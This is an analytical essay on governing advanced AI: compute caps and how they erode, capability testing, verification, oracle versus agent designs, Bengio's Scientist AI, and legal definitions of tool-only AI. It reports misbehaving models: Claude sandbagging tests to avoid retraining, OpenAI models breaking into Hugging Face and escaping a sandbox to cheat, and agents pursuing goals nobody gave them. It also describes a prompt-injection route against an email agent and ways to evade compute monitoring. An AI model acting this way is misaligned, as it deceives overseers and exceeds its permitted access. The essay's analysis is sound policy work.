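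To enforce the research ban, officials would interview researchers, track their jobs and protect whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to make this feasible. But the Soviet Union hid a much larger biological weapons programme, which is a discouraging precedent.

The United States and China would both have to agree to raise the cap, so it would be harder to relax than American chip export controls, which a single agency has repeatedly rewritten. Either government could still break the agreement.

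### How a fixed cap erodes

Better training methods may weaken a compute cap on language models faster than the 2.5-fold a year that Aguirre gives for image recognition. If the compute needed for a given level of performance falls threefold each year, then after three years a model trained within a cap of 10^25 FLOP could match one that would originally have needed 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP, 27 times the cap.

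The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study of 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. The study found that the compute needed halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). Anson Ho, who led the study, has since raised his estimate to around tenfold a year when later stages of training are included, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. He gave the new estimate in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026).

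*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher works, gives a still higher figure of about 60-fold per year. The figure measures how quickly developers can match an ability that some model already has.

| Yearly improvement | Source | What a cap of 10^25 FLOP permits after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | Low end of Epoch AI's range | What once took 8 × 10^25 |
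| 3× | 2024 study | What once took 2.7 × 10^26 |
| 10× | Epoch AI's best guess | What once took 10^28 |
| 50× | High end of Epoch AI's range | What once took about 10^30 |
| 60× | MIRI | What once took about 2 × 10^30 |

The bottom rows are hard to take literally, because nobody has come close to training a model with 10^30 FLOP. But even the best guess weakens the case for a fixed cap. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If methods also improve tenfold a year, the combined growth is fiftyfold. Freezing compute would not stop the improvement in methods, so it would slow progress by about two-fifths on a logarithmic scale.

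That calculation assumes that methods would improve just as fast under a cap, and they might not. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes, the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data. Both help large models more than small ones, so some of the apparent progress in methods may come from using the same methods at a larger scale, which a cap would prevent.

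The evidence for this is only suggestive. The experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP, and the paper extrapolates to models 100,000 times larger. Ho also points out that in the year before he wrote, models improved without much growth in training compute, probably because developers had better data. A compute cap wouldn't stop them from improving their data further.

Regulators could keep lowering the cap. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggests that an expert panel do this whenever a model reaches a given standard on a broad set of tests with less compute than before. In the EU, the Commission can already change the AI Act's threshold without a full vote of Parliament. But if the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, a cap of 10^25 FLOP would have to fall to 10^22 within three years to hold capability steady. Sixteen H100s can do that much training in a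 week, and the draft agreement would leave them unmonitored.

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) rates progress in training methods as almost impossible to reverse. Barnett, who also worked on the draft agreement, therefore wants governments to act early. The argument about timing is persuasive, because officials can move chips but can't make researchers forget a published technique. It also implies that a compute cap without a research ban mainly delays the development of more capable AI.

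### Gains after the main training run

After the main training run, developers post-train the model. This stage includes the reinforcement learning that produces "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* summarises research finding that reasoning models improved results on some benchmarks as much as the transformer did. It also reports that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it focused on post-training a smaller model. A cap that counted only the main run would therefore miss much of the recent progress.

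Distillation, which trains a smaller model on a larger model's outputs, creates another gap in a compute cap. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of a larger model's capabilities with 3% of the compute used to train the original, according to Epoch AI. Models that had already exceeded a new cap would still be available as teachers. A developer could use them to train a smaller model and stay well under the limit, unless the rules also counted the teacher's compute or banned distillation.

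Users can also get better results by letting a finished model work for longer or make several attempts, which uses compute that a training cap doesn't count. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that 10 to 100 times more training lets a developer get the same performance with about a tenth of the compute at each use. A developer under a cap could do the reverse, training less and using more compute on each answer. The extra cost would limit this, but perhaps not for long, because *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls 5- to 10-fold a year.

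Barnett notes that running a model with very large amounts of compute might still require a big cluster, which inspectors would already be watching. That would help against a state or company trying to run one extremely capable system, but not against many people each running a fairly dangerous one.

### Caps set by test results

Regulators could avoid the erosion problem by capping capability directly, but someone would then have to measure it. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as controlling when developers build AIs above a specified capability level.

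In *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), OpenAI proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would evolve, and developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. In a commentary with the same title, Stephen Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on education and technology, called the proposal a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". His criticism seems about right if OpenAI judges the safeguards, but too harsh if an outsider judges them.

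Downes notes that OpenAI refers to perplexity as a measure of progress. Perplexity usually means how well a model predicts text, and lower scores are better. One advantage of the measure is that models don't quickly reach a perfect score. But post-training can make a model much more capable at practical tasks without improving how well it predicts text.

Once every strong model gets nearly full marks on an ordinary test, the test can't distinguish a model just above the limit from one far beyond it. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index to avoid this problem, but a single score can hide differences in important skills. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, according to Epoch AI. On software engineering alone, Fable led by 167 to 164. A cap of 165 on the main index would have stopped Astra and allowed Fable, although Fable was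 better at the skill that probably matters more for automating AI research.

A model may also behave differently when it is tested. In a 2024 experiment by the testing organisation Apollo Research, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did worse on arithmetic questions after reading that a high score would lead to retraining that removed its mathematical ability. Under a cap, developers would also have reasons to want low scores, and could get them by testing a model with poor instructions or too little time. At present the usual worry is that companies tune models to do well on benchmarks.

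A further problem is that a full test needs a finished model. By then the developer has spent the money, and the model, if it is dangerous, already exists. The draft agreement partly addresses this by letting monitors examine a model during training and halt the run if its behaviour worries them.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes using tests to adjust a compute cap rather than to replace it. This seems better than replacing the cap with tests, since the cap still applies when a test misses something. But if models or developers keep test scores artificially low, regulators will set the cap too high.

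### What inspectors could check

No government has yet used any of these methods to enforce a cap on AI training. Some still need far more work than others.

| Method | Readiness | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and power records | In use | Small sites, and what the chips are doing |
| Chip registries and sales records | Records exist, but no global registry | Smuggled chips |
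| Inspectors, cameras and seals | Routine at nuclear sites | Undeclared sites |
| Readings of power, heat and network traffic | Sensors exist; interpreting them needs more research | Training disguised as ordinary use |
| Slow connections between chips | Hardware exists | Training methods that need less communication |
| Audited logs of computing | Detailed proposal | Compute rented elsewhere; mislabelled research |
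| Rerunning declared jobs to check them | Early research | Jobs that nobody declared |
| Controls built into chips | Prototypes at most | Older chips, unless someone modifies them |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | In use for other purposes | Small secret teams; research done by AI |

To enforce a cap on training compute, governments first have to find the chips. Satellites can reliably detect only sites with roughly 10,000 chips or more, and Scher and colleagues think it unclear how easily governments could find a site with 1,000. If 16 H100s take two years to reach the draft's ceiling, 1,000 of them would take about 12 days. A country could therefore break the agreement at a site too small for satellites to detect reliably, so enforcement would depend on sales records and informants. Smuggling has already kept large numbers of chips out of the sales records.

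Developers could also spread a training run over many small clusters. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, though a skilled adversary might disguise the traffic.

At a declared site, inspectors would need to distinguish training from ordinary use. With the methods of 2025, training required much faster connections between chips than serving customers did, so slow cables would let a company serve customers but make large training runs impractical. The distinction is less clear for reinforcement learning, because the model spends much of its time producing answers, as it does when serving customers.

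Controls inside the chips could eventually replace some visits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop controls that could withstand covert cheating by a capable government. If inspectors couldn't trust any method in the meantime, the draft agreement would require owners to switch the chips off. That would be easy to verify, but companies would also lose the income from existing models.

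*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) relies more on accounting. Each company would log the purpose of every computing job, publish a summary perhaps every two weeks, and have an outside auditor check it. Dean and Larsen consider the basic version too easy to cheat but think extra measures could limit the error to about 6%.

Whether 6% is good enough depends on the restriction. It might be acceptable for a rule about what share of its chips a company devotes to research, but it would be far from enough on its own for a hard ceiling. The largest known data centre has computing capacity equivalent to 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI, and 6% of that could perform 10^24 FLOP in about three hours.

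The draft agreement also allows inspections of suspicious sites, with access within 24 hours and up to 20 visits a year in each country. But the American-Chinese council must approve each visit by consensus, so either country could block an inspection on its own soil, much as the Soviet Union could have done at the UN Security Council. Each country could still use its own intelligence agencies, which Scher and colleagues expect to do much of the monitoring.

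All of this becomes much harder once someone has trained a dangerous model. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but Barnett points out that a few are enough to run it. Inspectors would have to watch small clusters everywhere or rely on the owner to delete the model. The weights of the best open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, so a government that had deleted every copy would have no good way to prove it.

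## Question-answering AI and the pull towards agents

Caps on training do little about a powerful model that already exists. An oracle design is meant to make such a model safe by limiting it to answering questions, leaving people to decide whether to act on the answers. ChatGPT was close to an oracle when it launched, but within about two years OpenAI was selling agents.

### The debate over oracles and tools

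Holden Karnofsky, who then co-led the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the best-known case for tool AI in 2012, in an essay that *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces in part. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one but doesn't drive the car. He argued that Google Maps has no motive to trick anyone. In his scheme, a tool and an agent both first calculate which action would best achieve some aim. The tool then explains that action to a person, while the agent carries it out. If programmers can separate calculating the best action from carrying it out, they can build a system that does only the calculation.

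Eliezer Yudkowsky replied in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) that explaining an action is much harder than it sounds. An AI might propose a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and biologists might have no way to check the claim. Programmers could tell the AI to prefer plans that people understand, but then it would be choosing its answers partly for their effect on people. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a reader, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the AI replies that death is certain and near. The patient then commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

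Stuart Armstrong raised a related problem in *Tools versus agents*. An AI asked to prevent human suffering could propose curing all diseases, but it could also propose killing everyone. A person would reject the second plan if the AI described it plainly, but a summary might leave out the deaths. Katja Grace, who ran an online reading group on AI risk, suggested a partial remedy in *Superintelligence 16*. A tool could search for plans that would work if someone followed them, rather than for words that would persuade someone to follow them. It would then have no reason to disguise a terrible plan, although the user might still miss the flaw.

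*Thinking inside the box*, which Armstrong co-wrote, concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, his co-author Nick Bostrom compared oracles with three other designs. A genie carries out one command and waits for the next, a sovereign pursues long-range aims on its own, and a tool is not designed to pursue goals. According to *Superintelligence 15*, Grace's guide to the relevant chapter, Bostrom thought each type could more or less imitate the others, so the choice between them would not limit what a system could ultimately do. An oracle that worked perfectly would also give enormous power to whoever asked the questions.

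Bostrom was sceptical of tools too. To replace a superintelligent agent, a tool would need a very powerful internal search for solutions, and that search might produce plans such as acquiring more computers or removing people who could interrupt it. He thought it might be better to build the system openly as an agent, so that programmers could see its goals.

Neither side described today's language models very well. They learned to answer questions by predicting text, without anyone writing down a goal for them, which is closer to what Karnofsky expected. But they also learned to imitate people who have goals. The essayist Gwern Branwen wrote that agent-like behaviour inside a tool had seemed mostly theoretical to him until he saw how well GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, could imitate an agent.

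### The cost of a person at every step

Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) gives the fullest account of why oracles and tools might not last. It describes two pressures, and the better known is economic. A tool needs a person to carry out or approve each step, which slows it down.

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, shows how much a person's share of a job limits the gain from faster AI. If the person accounts for a share *h* of the time the job takes, and the AI's part becomes *k* times faster, the whole job becomes 1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*k*) times faster. When the person takes half the time, a tenfold improvement in the AI makes the job only 1.8 times faster, and even an infinitely fast AI can only double the speed. A company therefore gains more by removing the person as the AI gets faster.

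The person may eventually make the results worse as well. In "advanced chess", where people compete with the help of chess programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. From around 2007, according to Gwern, games were increasingly decided by human errors, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

Karnofsky thought advising people was the natural way for software to work, but Yudkowsky pointed out that most software acts without human approval. A car adjusts its fuel mixture without the driver's approval, because the driver's opinion wouldn't be worth the effort of getting it.

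The strength of the economic pressure towards agents depends on how often a person has to step in. Grace noted that a daily check would barely slow an AI that did a vast amount of work in between, whereas a person who had to understand every decision would slow it down badly. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) offers another reason to doubt that agents will take over everything. Drexler objected to picturing advanced AI as a single agent and described it as a collection of services instead. Many of those services, such as translating a contract, require little independent action. Gwern accepted that regulation and fear of rare disasters could slow the adoption of agents, but he expected the pressure to continue.

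### How acting improves the answers

An AI that can choose what to compute, look up or test will often give better answers than one that works only with what it has been given. This second pressure would exist even if nobody minded waiting for a person.

Suppose an engineer wants to find, to within a tenth of a degree, the temperature between 0 and 100 degrees at which a part fails. With tests at random temperatures, this would take on the order of a thousand tests. An AI that chooses each temperature can start at 50 and halve the remaining range with each test, so it needs ten. Gwern cites the general result that, for simple problems of this kind, choosing the examples reduces the number needed from roughly 1/ε to roughly log(1/ε), where ε is the error the user will accept.

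Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo is his best-known practical example. It first learned to predict the moves in human games, which made it strong. It became superhuman by playing against itself, because it could then explore positions that no human game had reached.

Gwern also offers a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. An agent can always decline to act, in which case it is a tool, so the option of acting can only help, provided the agent has enough data to learn when acting is useful. The proof is correct, but it doesn't show how large the advantage is. It also depends on a very broad idea of action, which includes attention, the mechanism by which a network decides which parts of its input to concentrate on. Every leading language model already uses attention, and people don't worry about an oracle that acts only in this sense. The argument is stronger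 evidence that a good oracle will make many choices while it works than that it needs access to outside systems such as bank accounts.

Suppose a city council asks a model whether banning older diesel cars reduced hospital admissions for asthma. If the model has to answer in a single reply, it can only summarise what it learned in training, and it may miss last year's studies or invent one. With search and code, it could find two recent studies that disagree, download the admissions data and repeat the analysis. If admissions fell suddenly in one district, it could search local news, find that a hospital had closed there, and correct for it. Nobody could have listed these steps in advance, because each one depended on the result of the last.

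A strict oracle could still do this work by telling a council employee what to search for and which program to run. If the job took 40 steps, each needing ten seconds of computing and one minute of human effort, it would take about 47 minutes, compared with seven for the computing alone. Most employees would soon ask for a version that ran the searches itself.

OpenAI's BrowseComp test, published in April 2025, measured the benefit of browsing on questions whose answers are hard to find online but easy to check. The company's GPT-4o model answered 0.6% correctly from memory and 1.9% when it could browse. A stronger reasoning model, o1, reached 9.9% without browsing. Deep research, a system OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning to plan and revise its own searches, reached 51.5%. Its training had included similar tasks, so the gap overstates how much search helps with ordinary questions.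 Still, web access alone helped GPT-4o very little, and most of the gain seems to have come from learning how to search.

### From ChatGPT to the agents of 2026

ChatGPT began as a text-only system. When OpenAI gave it browsing and code, at first it typically made a search or two and then answered. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, which could reason for longer before replying. Deep research followed in February 2025 and could spend up to half an hour on a question. Two months later, OpenAI's o3 could search the web or run a program on its own in the middle of its reasoning.

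Deep research is an oracle to its user, who asks a question and receives a report. By the usual definition it is also an agent, because to write the report it takes a long series of actions towards a goal, with nobody directing each step. Developers could therefore arrive at agents by improving the answers, without abandoning question-answering.

Demand for plain answers has remained large. When OpenAI's economists and outside academics classified a sample of ChatGPT messages sent between May 2024 and June 2025, 49% were requests for information or advice, and another 40% were requests for a piece of work, such as a draft or some code. An oracle could have handled most of both. Anthropic found in August 2025 that users handed over a whole task in 77% of the business traffic it sampled from its developer interface, compared with about half of the conversations in its Claude app. Not all of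 these tasks needed an agent, since some were as simple as translating a page. But the figures suggest that the economic pressure towards agents is strongest where companies build AI into their own software and have no employee waiting to read each reply.

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to a test, in one of the most serious incidents so far. Bostrom had worried that an oracle might change the world to make its questions easier. The OpenAI models were agents with tools, but they broke in for a similar reason, to do better on the questions they had been given.

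### Scientist AI

The most developed attempt to avoid this problem comes from Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. He and his colleagues proposed a non-agentic system called Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Later that year, in June, he founded the non-profit LawZero in Montreal with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026). In September 2026, Bengio wrote in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* that recent agents had escaped containment to cheat and had pursued goals nobody had given them.

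Bengio thinks current training accidentally gives models goals, first by teaching them to imitate people, who have goals, and then by rewarding them for answers people like. Scientist AI is an attempt to train a superintelligence that never has goals, whereas most earlier work on oracles tried to contain one that might already have them.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes first using software to rewrite the training data so that it separates facts from claims. If a blogger writes that a drug is safe, the data would record only that the blogger wrote this. The system, called the Predictor, would then have to explain why the blogger wrote it, and one possible explanation is always that the claim is true. A user who asked whether the drug was safe would get the Predictor's own estimate rather than an imitation of what people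 tend to write.

The Predictor approximates P₀(· | Dₙ), the probabilities an ideal reasoner would reach by updating the prior beliefs P₀ on the dataset Dₙ. For difficult questions, a second component generates intermediate statements, like the steps of a proof. The Predictor estimates how likely each one is, and people can inspect the whole chain.

The most important rule, which Bengio and colleagues call consequence invariance, is that training must never reward the Predictor for what happens after it gives an answer. Developers could not even choose between two versions by comparing how accurate their forecasts proved in use, because a forecaster can improve its record by influencing events. They could add the outcomes to the data for a later model, but only as ordinary observations.

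This would rule out some profitable methods. Gwern describes how YouTube stopped using a system that predicted which video someone would watch next and adopted one that learned from the later effects of its recommendations. The lead researcher called the new system the site's largest improvement from a single launch in two years, and said it could lead users "toward a different state".

#### The safety argument

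Bengio and colleagues try to show that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. They consider harms that would require many coordinated false answers, such as repeatedly telling its operators that the steps of a harmful plan are safe. Their bound is

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

where R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any given level of training error, before training favours some over others, and C is the most that training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, for example, the risk would be at most one in a million.

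The inequality is simple, so the argument depends almost entirely on whether R and C are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because coordinated deception requires many precise errors, and that C is modest because nothing in training rewards those errors. But the errors need not be independent. A single bias, such as a tendency to underrate one type of danger, could produce thousands of consistent mistakes. Training would penalise the bias wherever the data exposed it, but the bias might survive where data were scarce.

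Bengio and colleagues discuss several objections in the paper. One is that the Predictor might contain a hidden process with its own aims, which researchers call an inner optimiser. They answer that such a process would have to show up in the explanations or keep making coordinated errors of a kind they consider rare. They concede that a model might hold beliefs it can't express in language, so the explanations might not reveal everything.

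It is also unclear whether the distinction between facts and claims would hold in subjects such as politics, where nearly all the data are claims. The paper treats this as an assumption that researchers still have to test.

Self-fulfilling forecasts pose a different problem. If a widely trusted AI predicts a run on a bank, customers may withdraw their money and make the prediction true. A reassuring forecast might also have come true, so accuracy alone can't determine which one to publish. In the proposed design, separate software would choose by explicit rules that people could audit. That seems better than leaving the choice to the Predictor, but the system as a whole would still be deciding what happens to the bank.

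#### What LawZero has built

Scientist AI was still mostly a design in late 2026. The paper gives requirements for the software that separates facts from claims, but no finished algorithm. In July Nvidia donated computing resources that LawZero (2026) said would be essential for training and evaluating core components at scale. In late November LawZero's research page listed papers but no released model. One of the papers reports that existing open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could detect when researchers had disturbed their internal activity. The experiments may help with safety research, but they don't test whether a Scientist AI would work.

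The first major use of the Predictor, a question-answering AI, may be inside agents. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) proposes using it as a guardrail that would estimate whether another AI's planned action could cause harm and block the action if the risk were too high. LawZero also says it is researching agentic extensions of its own. The safety argument for the Predictor doesn't cover agents built on top of it or deliberate misuse.

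LawZero maintains that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety, because the honesty that makes the Predictor useful also makes deception unlikely. This doesn't address Gwern's comparison between a system that learns from a fixed collection of data and one that can get the data it needs. Scientist AI could gain some of the second system's advantage if separate software ran searches and experiments for it, but someone would have to make that software safe too.

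### Whether the oracle shared isolation's weakness

Restricting an AI product to answering questions had the same basic weakness as isolating it, because the people who could remove the restriction gained from doing so. More people could remove this restriction than could end isolation, since both customers and the developer could do it.

Limiting AI to answering questions was also easier to give up gradually than isolating it. Connecting an isolated model to the internet is a recognisable event, but a question-answering model can go from one search to ten and then to a hundred. Each step improves the answers, and there is no obvious point at which someone has to decide to build an agent. Question-answering may well survive as a popular service, but that gives companies no reason to stop selling agents too.

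Scientist AI instead places the restriction in training. A customer could still make an agent by connecting the Predictor to other software, but this alone would not give the Predictor goals, which would have to come from training. Few buyers would want to retrain a guardrail to be less honest about danger. Buyers might well want it to block less, but they could do that without retraining it, by raising the level of risk at which it intervenes.

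## Whether a tool-only rule could be defined and enforced in law

Companies and their customers both gain from turning question-answering systems into agents, so keeping AI a tool would probably require a law. That law would have to define the difference between a tool and an agent in words that a court could apply to products that don't exist yet.

### Who proposes such a rule

The most detailed proposal, Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, targets systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Aguirre counts a system as strongly autonomous if it can carry out complex, multi-step tasks in the real world without much human oversight, or "can easily be made to perform" them. A developer could escape strict liability by showing that a system is "passive", meaning that it could do very little without direct human control "even under modest modification".

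Regulators would later add licences based on how many of the three properties a system has. Developers could freely train a system with one property. A system with two would need registration before training and independent safety audits before release. A system with all three would need approval before training and a built-in kill switch that nobody could remove. Aguirre hopes most companies would decide not to build such systems.

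Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, focus on how the software works. They worked at Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's models attacked the following year. They sort systems into five levels by how much the model controls the program around it:

1. The program only displays the model's output.
2. The model chooses between paths that a programmer wrote.
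3. The model picks a tool, such as a search engine, and decides what to enter.
4. The model decides which steps to take and when to stop.
5. The model writes new code and runs it.

Mitchell and colleagues would have developers stop short of the fifth level, the only one that counts as fully autonomous. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers showed more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and people discovered the mistake by comparing warning systems. They also found "no clear benefit" in full autonomy, which is hard to accept now that many programmers use assistants that write and run code, although a useful product can still be dangerous.

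### Laws and bills that limit autonomy

No legislature seems to have passed a general tool-only mandate, but some have required a human decision in particular situations. California's SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect in July 2027. No other US state had such a ban, according to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026).

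An employer that relies primarily on the system must have a person corroborate the result and must tell the worker it has done so. The act, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), lets that person use the same data that produced the result. A manager could therefore check a poor productivity score against the figures behind it without speaking to the worker. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, plus anything a court awards.

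Military bills follow the same pattern. The Senate's draft defence bill of June 2026 would have barred AI from launching nuclear weapons or killing people without "appropriate levels of human judgment", according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). The word "appropriate" gives the Pentagon a lot of discretion. A bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand is more specific and would require a senior defence official to approve each use on a list of "high-consequence actions", according to Gizmodo.

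The European Union's AI Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the Act's definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models already cover them. A model's autonomy and use of tools can count towards designating it a systemic risk. That designation brings extra duties but doesn't prohibit anything. The Commission calls its thinking on agents preliminary.

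The AI Act comes closest to a tool-only rule in its treatment of high-risk uses, such as hiring, policing and access to essential services. Developers must design systems for these uses so that people can oversee them effectively. When a system identifies someone remotely by their face or other biometrics, two people must generally confirm the match before anyone acts on it. These duties were to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027 for most of the listed uses, according to the law firm Arthur Cox.

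At least one American bill, Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, introduced in July 2026, would require online platforms to admit authorised shopping agents "on the same terms as a user", according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Warner cited the Hugging Face attack when he presented the package of bills that includes the Act, so even a lawmaker worried about rogue agents may want consumers to have agents of their own.

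### Three definitions and four products

These proposals suggest defining what a tool-only rule forbids by a system's design (Mitchell and colleagues), by what it can do (Aguirre), or by what someone uses it for (California). The table applies each definition to the same four products. The design definition uses the fifth level of the scale, and the use definition assumes a list like the EU's.

| Product | Design: does the model write and run code? | Capability: could it easily do long tasks alone? | Use: does it make a listed decision? |
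|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with search | Allowed, unless it also writes code to do sums | Caught if the model is strong, even though it only reads and replies | Allowed, unless someone uses it for a listed decision |
| Coding assistant that runs its own code | Caught, even in a sealed sandbox | Caught if the model is strong | Usually missed |
| Assistant that sends email on a schedule | Missed | Missed if the model is weak | Caught only if the emails carry out a listed decision |
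| Question-answering model that a user's program calls in a loop | Missed when the developer sells it | Caught, along with every other strong general model | Caught only for listed decisions, however the user built it |

The design definition is the easiest to check, because an engineer can read the program. But it puts a chatbot that writes two lines of code to work out a mortgage payment in the same category as an agent that rewrites a company's software. Mitchell and colleagues partly avoid this by objecting to code that goes "beyond predefined constraints". A court would then have to decide which constraints count, and constraints can fail, as when OpenAI's models got out of their sealed test environment.

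The same definition does not cover the email assistant. Suppose it reads the inbox at eight each morning and replies using functions that its developer wrote. It never writes code, but a stranger could send it a message with hidden instructions to forward confidential files.

A design rule could instead be based on what the software can access. Adam Leon Smith's *AI Agents Under EU Law* reports that Spain's data protection authority adopted a "rule of 2" in guidance from February 2026. In the version Meta published in 2025, an unsupervised agent may have at most two of these three: exposure to untrusted material, access to private data, and the ability to change things or communicate outside. The email assistant has all three, so a person would have to supervise it.

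Aguirre's capability definition is the only one of the three that covers the question-answering model before a user puts it in a loop. But it would also cover almost any strong general model, including the "passive 'oracles'" that *Engineering the future*, a chapter of his essay, would keep legal. He lists GPT-4 as a system without strong autonomy, even though Auto-GPT had turned it into a simple agent within weeks of its release and he had noted in 2024 that a wrapper could make language models into agents. He could reply that Auto-GPT was bad at long tasks, so GPT-4 still couldn't "perform" them. That is fair, but a model's legal status would then depend on how good it was, and the definition would cover the better models of 2026.

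Regulators could narrow the definition by judging the whole product instead of the model. A chatbot on the developer's own website would then count as passive because the developer controls what surrounds the model, but the same model sold through an API would not. Companies could keep their safe harbour by selling only the chatbot, but they would lose the business customers who build AI into their own software.

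A definition based on use avoids these problems because it applies however the system was built. An employer that fires people by algorithm breaks California's law whether it used an expensive agent or a spreadsheet formula that learned from data. But a list of uses can cover only harms that lawmakers thought of. The models that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test, which no ordinary list of sensitive decisions would have included. Use-based rules can protect people from careless automated decisions, but they do much less about the loss of control that worries Aguirre.

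### Guns, gun kits and medical devices

Lawmakers have regulated convertible products before. American law defines a machine gun as a weapon that fires more than one shot automatically "by a single function of the trigger" or "can be readily restored" to do so, as the Supreme Court explained in *Garland v. Cargill* (2024).

The case concerned bump stocks, accessories that use a rifle's recoil to bump the trigger rapidly against the shooter's finger. After a gunman used them in Las Vegas in 2017, in the deadliest mass shooting in American history, the federal firearms agency classified them as machine guns. The court ruled 6–3 that the agency had exceeded its authority, because the trigger still moved for every shot. Justice Clarence Thomas compared the device to a shooter with a "lightning-fast trigger finger", as The Trace (2024) reported.

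A tool-only rule could fail in the same way. If the law defined an agent as software that takes several actions after a single human approval, a company could sell an assistant that asks for approval before every action and lets the user give it by holding down the Enter key. A court that read this definition as closely as the *Cargill* majority read the one before it might find that a human had approved each step. The majority based its decision on the trigger and the word "automatically", so the case offers little guidance on what "readily" means.

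The court came closer to that question in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* in March 2025. Federal law also regulates as a firearm any weapon that "may readily be converted" to fire. According to Langholz's *Garland v. VanDerStok* (2025), companies had been selling kits of parts that buyers could turn into working guns within minutes using common hand tools. The court voted 7–2 to uphold a rule that covers such kits. It didn't decide how much work a kit can require and still count as a firearm, and kits that require more expertise or special tools may still fall outside the law, as the Network for Public Health Law's *Bondi v. VanDerStok* notes.

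The firearms agency judges "readily" by factors such as time, skill, equipment and cost. By these standards, a question-answering model is at least as easy to convert as a gun kit, since free agent software takes minutes to install and requires no special equipment. So courts could probably apply a phrase like Aguirre's "can easily be made to". The comparison is weaker on what the law would disrupt, because millions of people use question-answering models without ever converting them, while a gun kit has almost no use except to become a gun.

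In the United States, a product is legally a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) infers that intent from labels, advertising and the circumstances of sale. A phone app that switches on a light is not a medical device, but it can become one if the maker promotes it to doctors for examining patients.

Under an intended-use test, most leading AI developers would have trouble denying that they sell agents, because they advertise them. After a law passed, though, a company could change its advertising, label the product "for question-answering only" and let customers work out how to use it as an agent. Rules like the FDA's wouldn't easily stop this, because under them a company doesn't intend an unapproved use just because it knows doctors use its product that way.

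Medical device law already contains something close to a tool-only rule. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that advises health professionals from device regulation, on conditions that include letting them review the basis for each recommendation so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software. This is stricter than only requiring a person to click "approve". It also depends on the user being able to judge the reasons and being at risk of losing a licence for ignoring them, which is not true of most people who use an AI assistant.

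### Who would be liable, and what inspectors could see

California's SB 947 makes the employer responsible because the employer makes the decision. Once someone shows that an automated system played a part, the employer has to prove either that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. This is sensible because only the employer knows how it used the system.

Aguirre would instead hold developers and hosts responsible, not end users. A host is a company that runs the model for others, often a cloud provider. Liability would be joint, so a victim could recover the full amount from any responsible company, and executives could face criminal charges for the worst conduct. This would put pressure on the companies best able to change the product. But if a user wrote the loop that turned a harmless product into an agent, the developer would be paying for the user's decision.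 The EU's new product liability rules, which apply from December 2026, are narrower. They make companies strictly liable for defective software, so they may not cover an agent that works as designed.

Hosts also have the most useful evidence. Their logs show how often a customer calls a model, how quickly each call follows the last, and whether the results of earlier actions appear in the next question. Calls that continue all night without pauses are probably automated, but they might come from an agent or from a program translating 10,000 product descriptions. To find out which, the host would have to read the customer's data or ask the customer.

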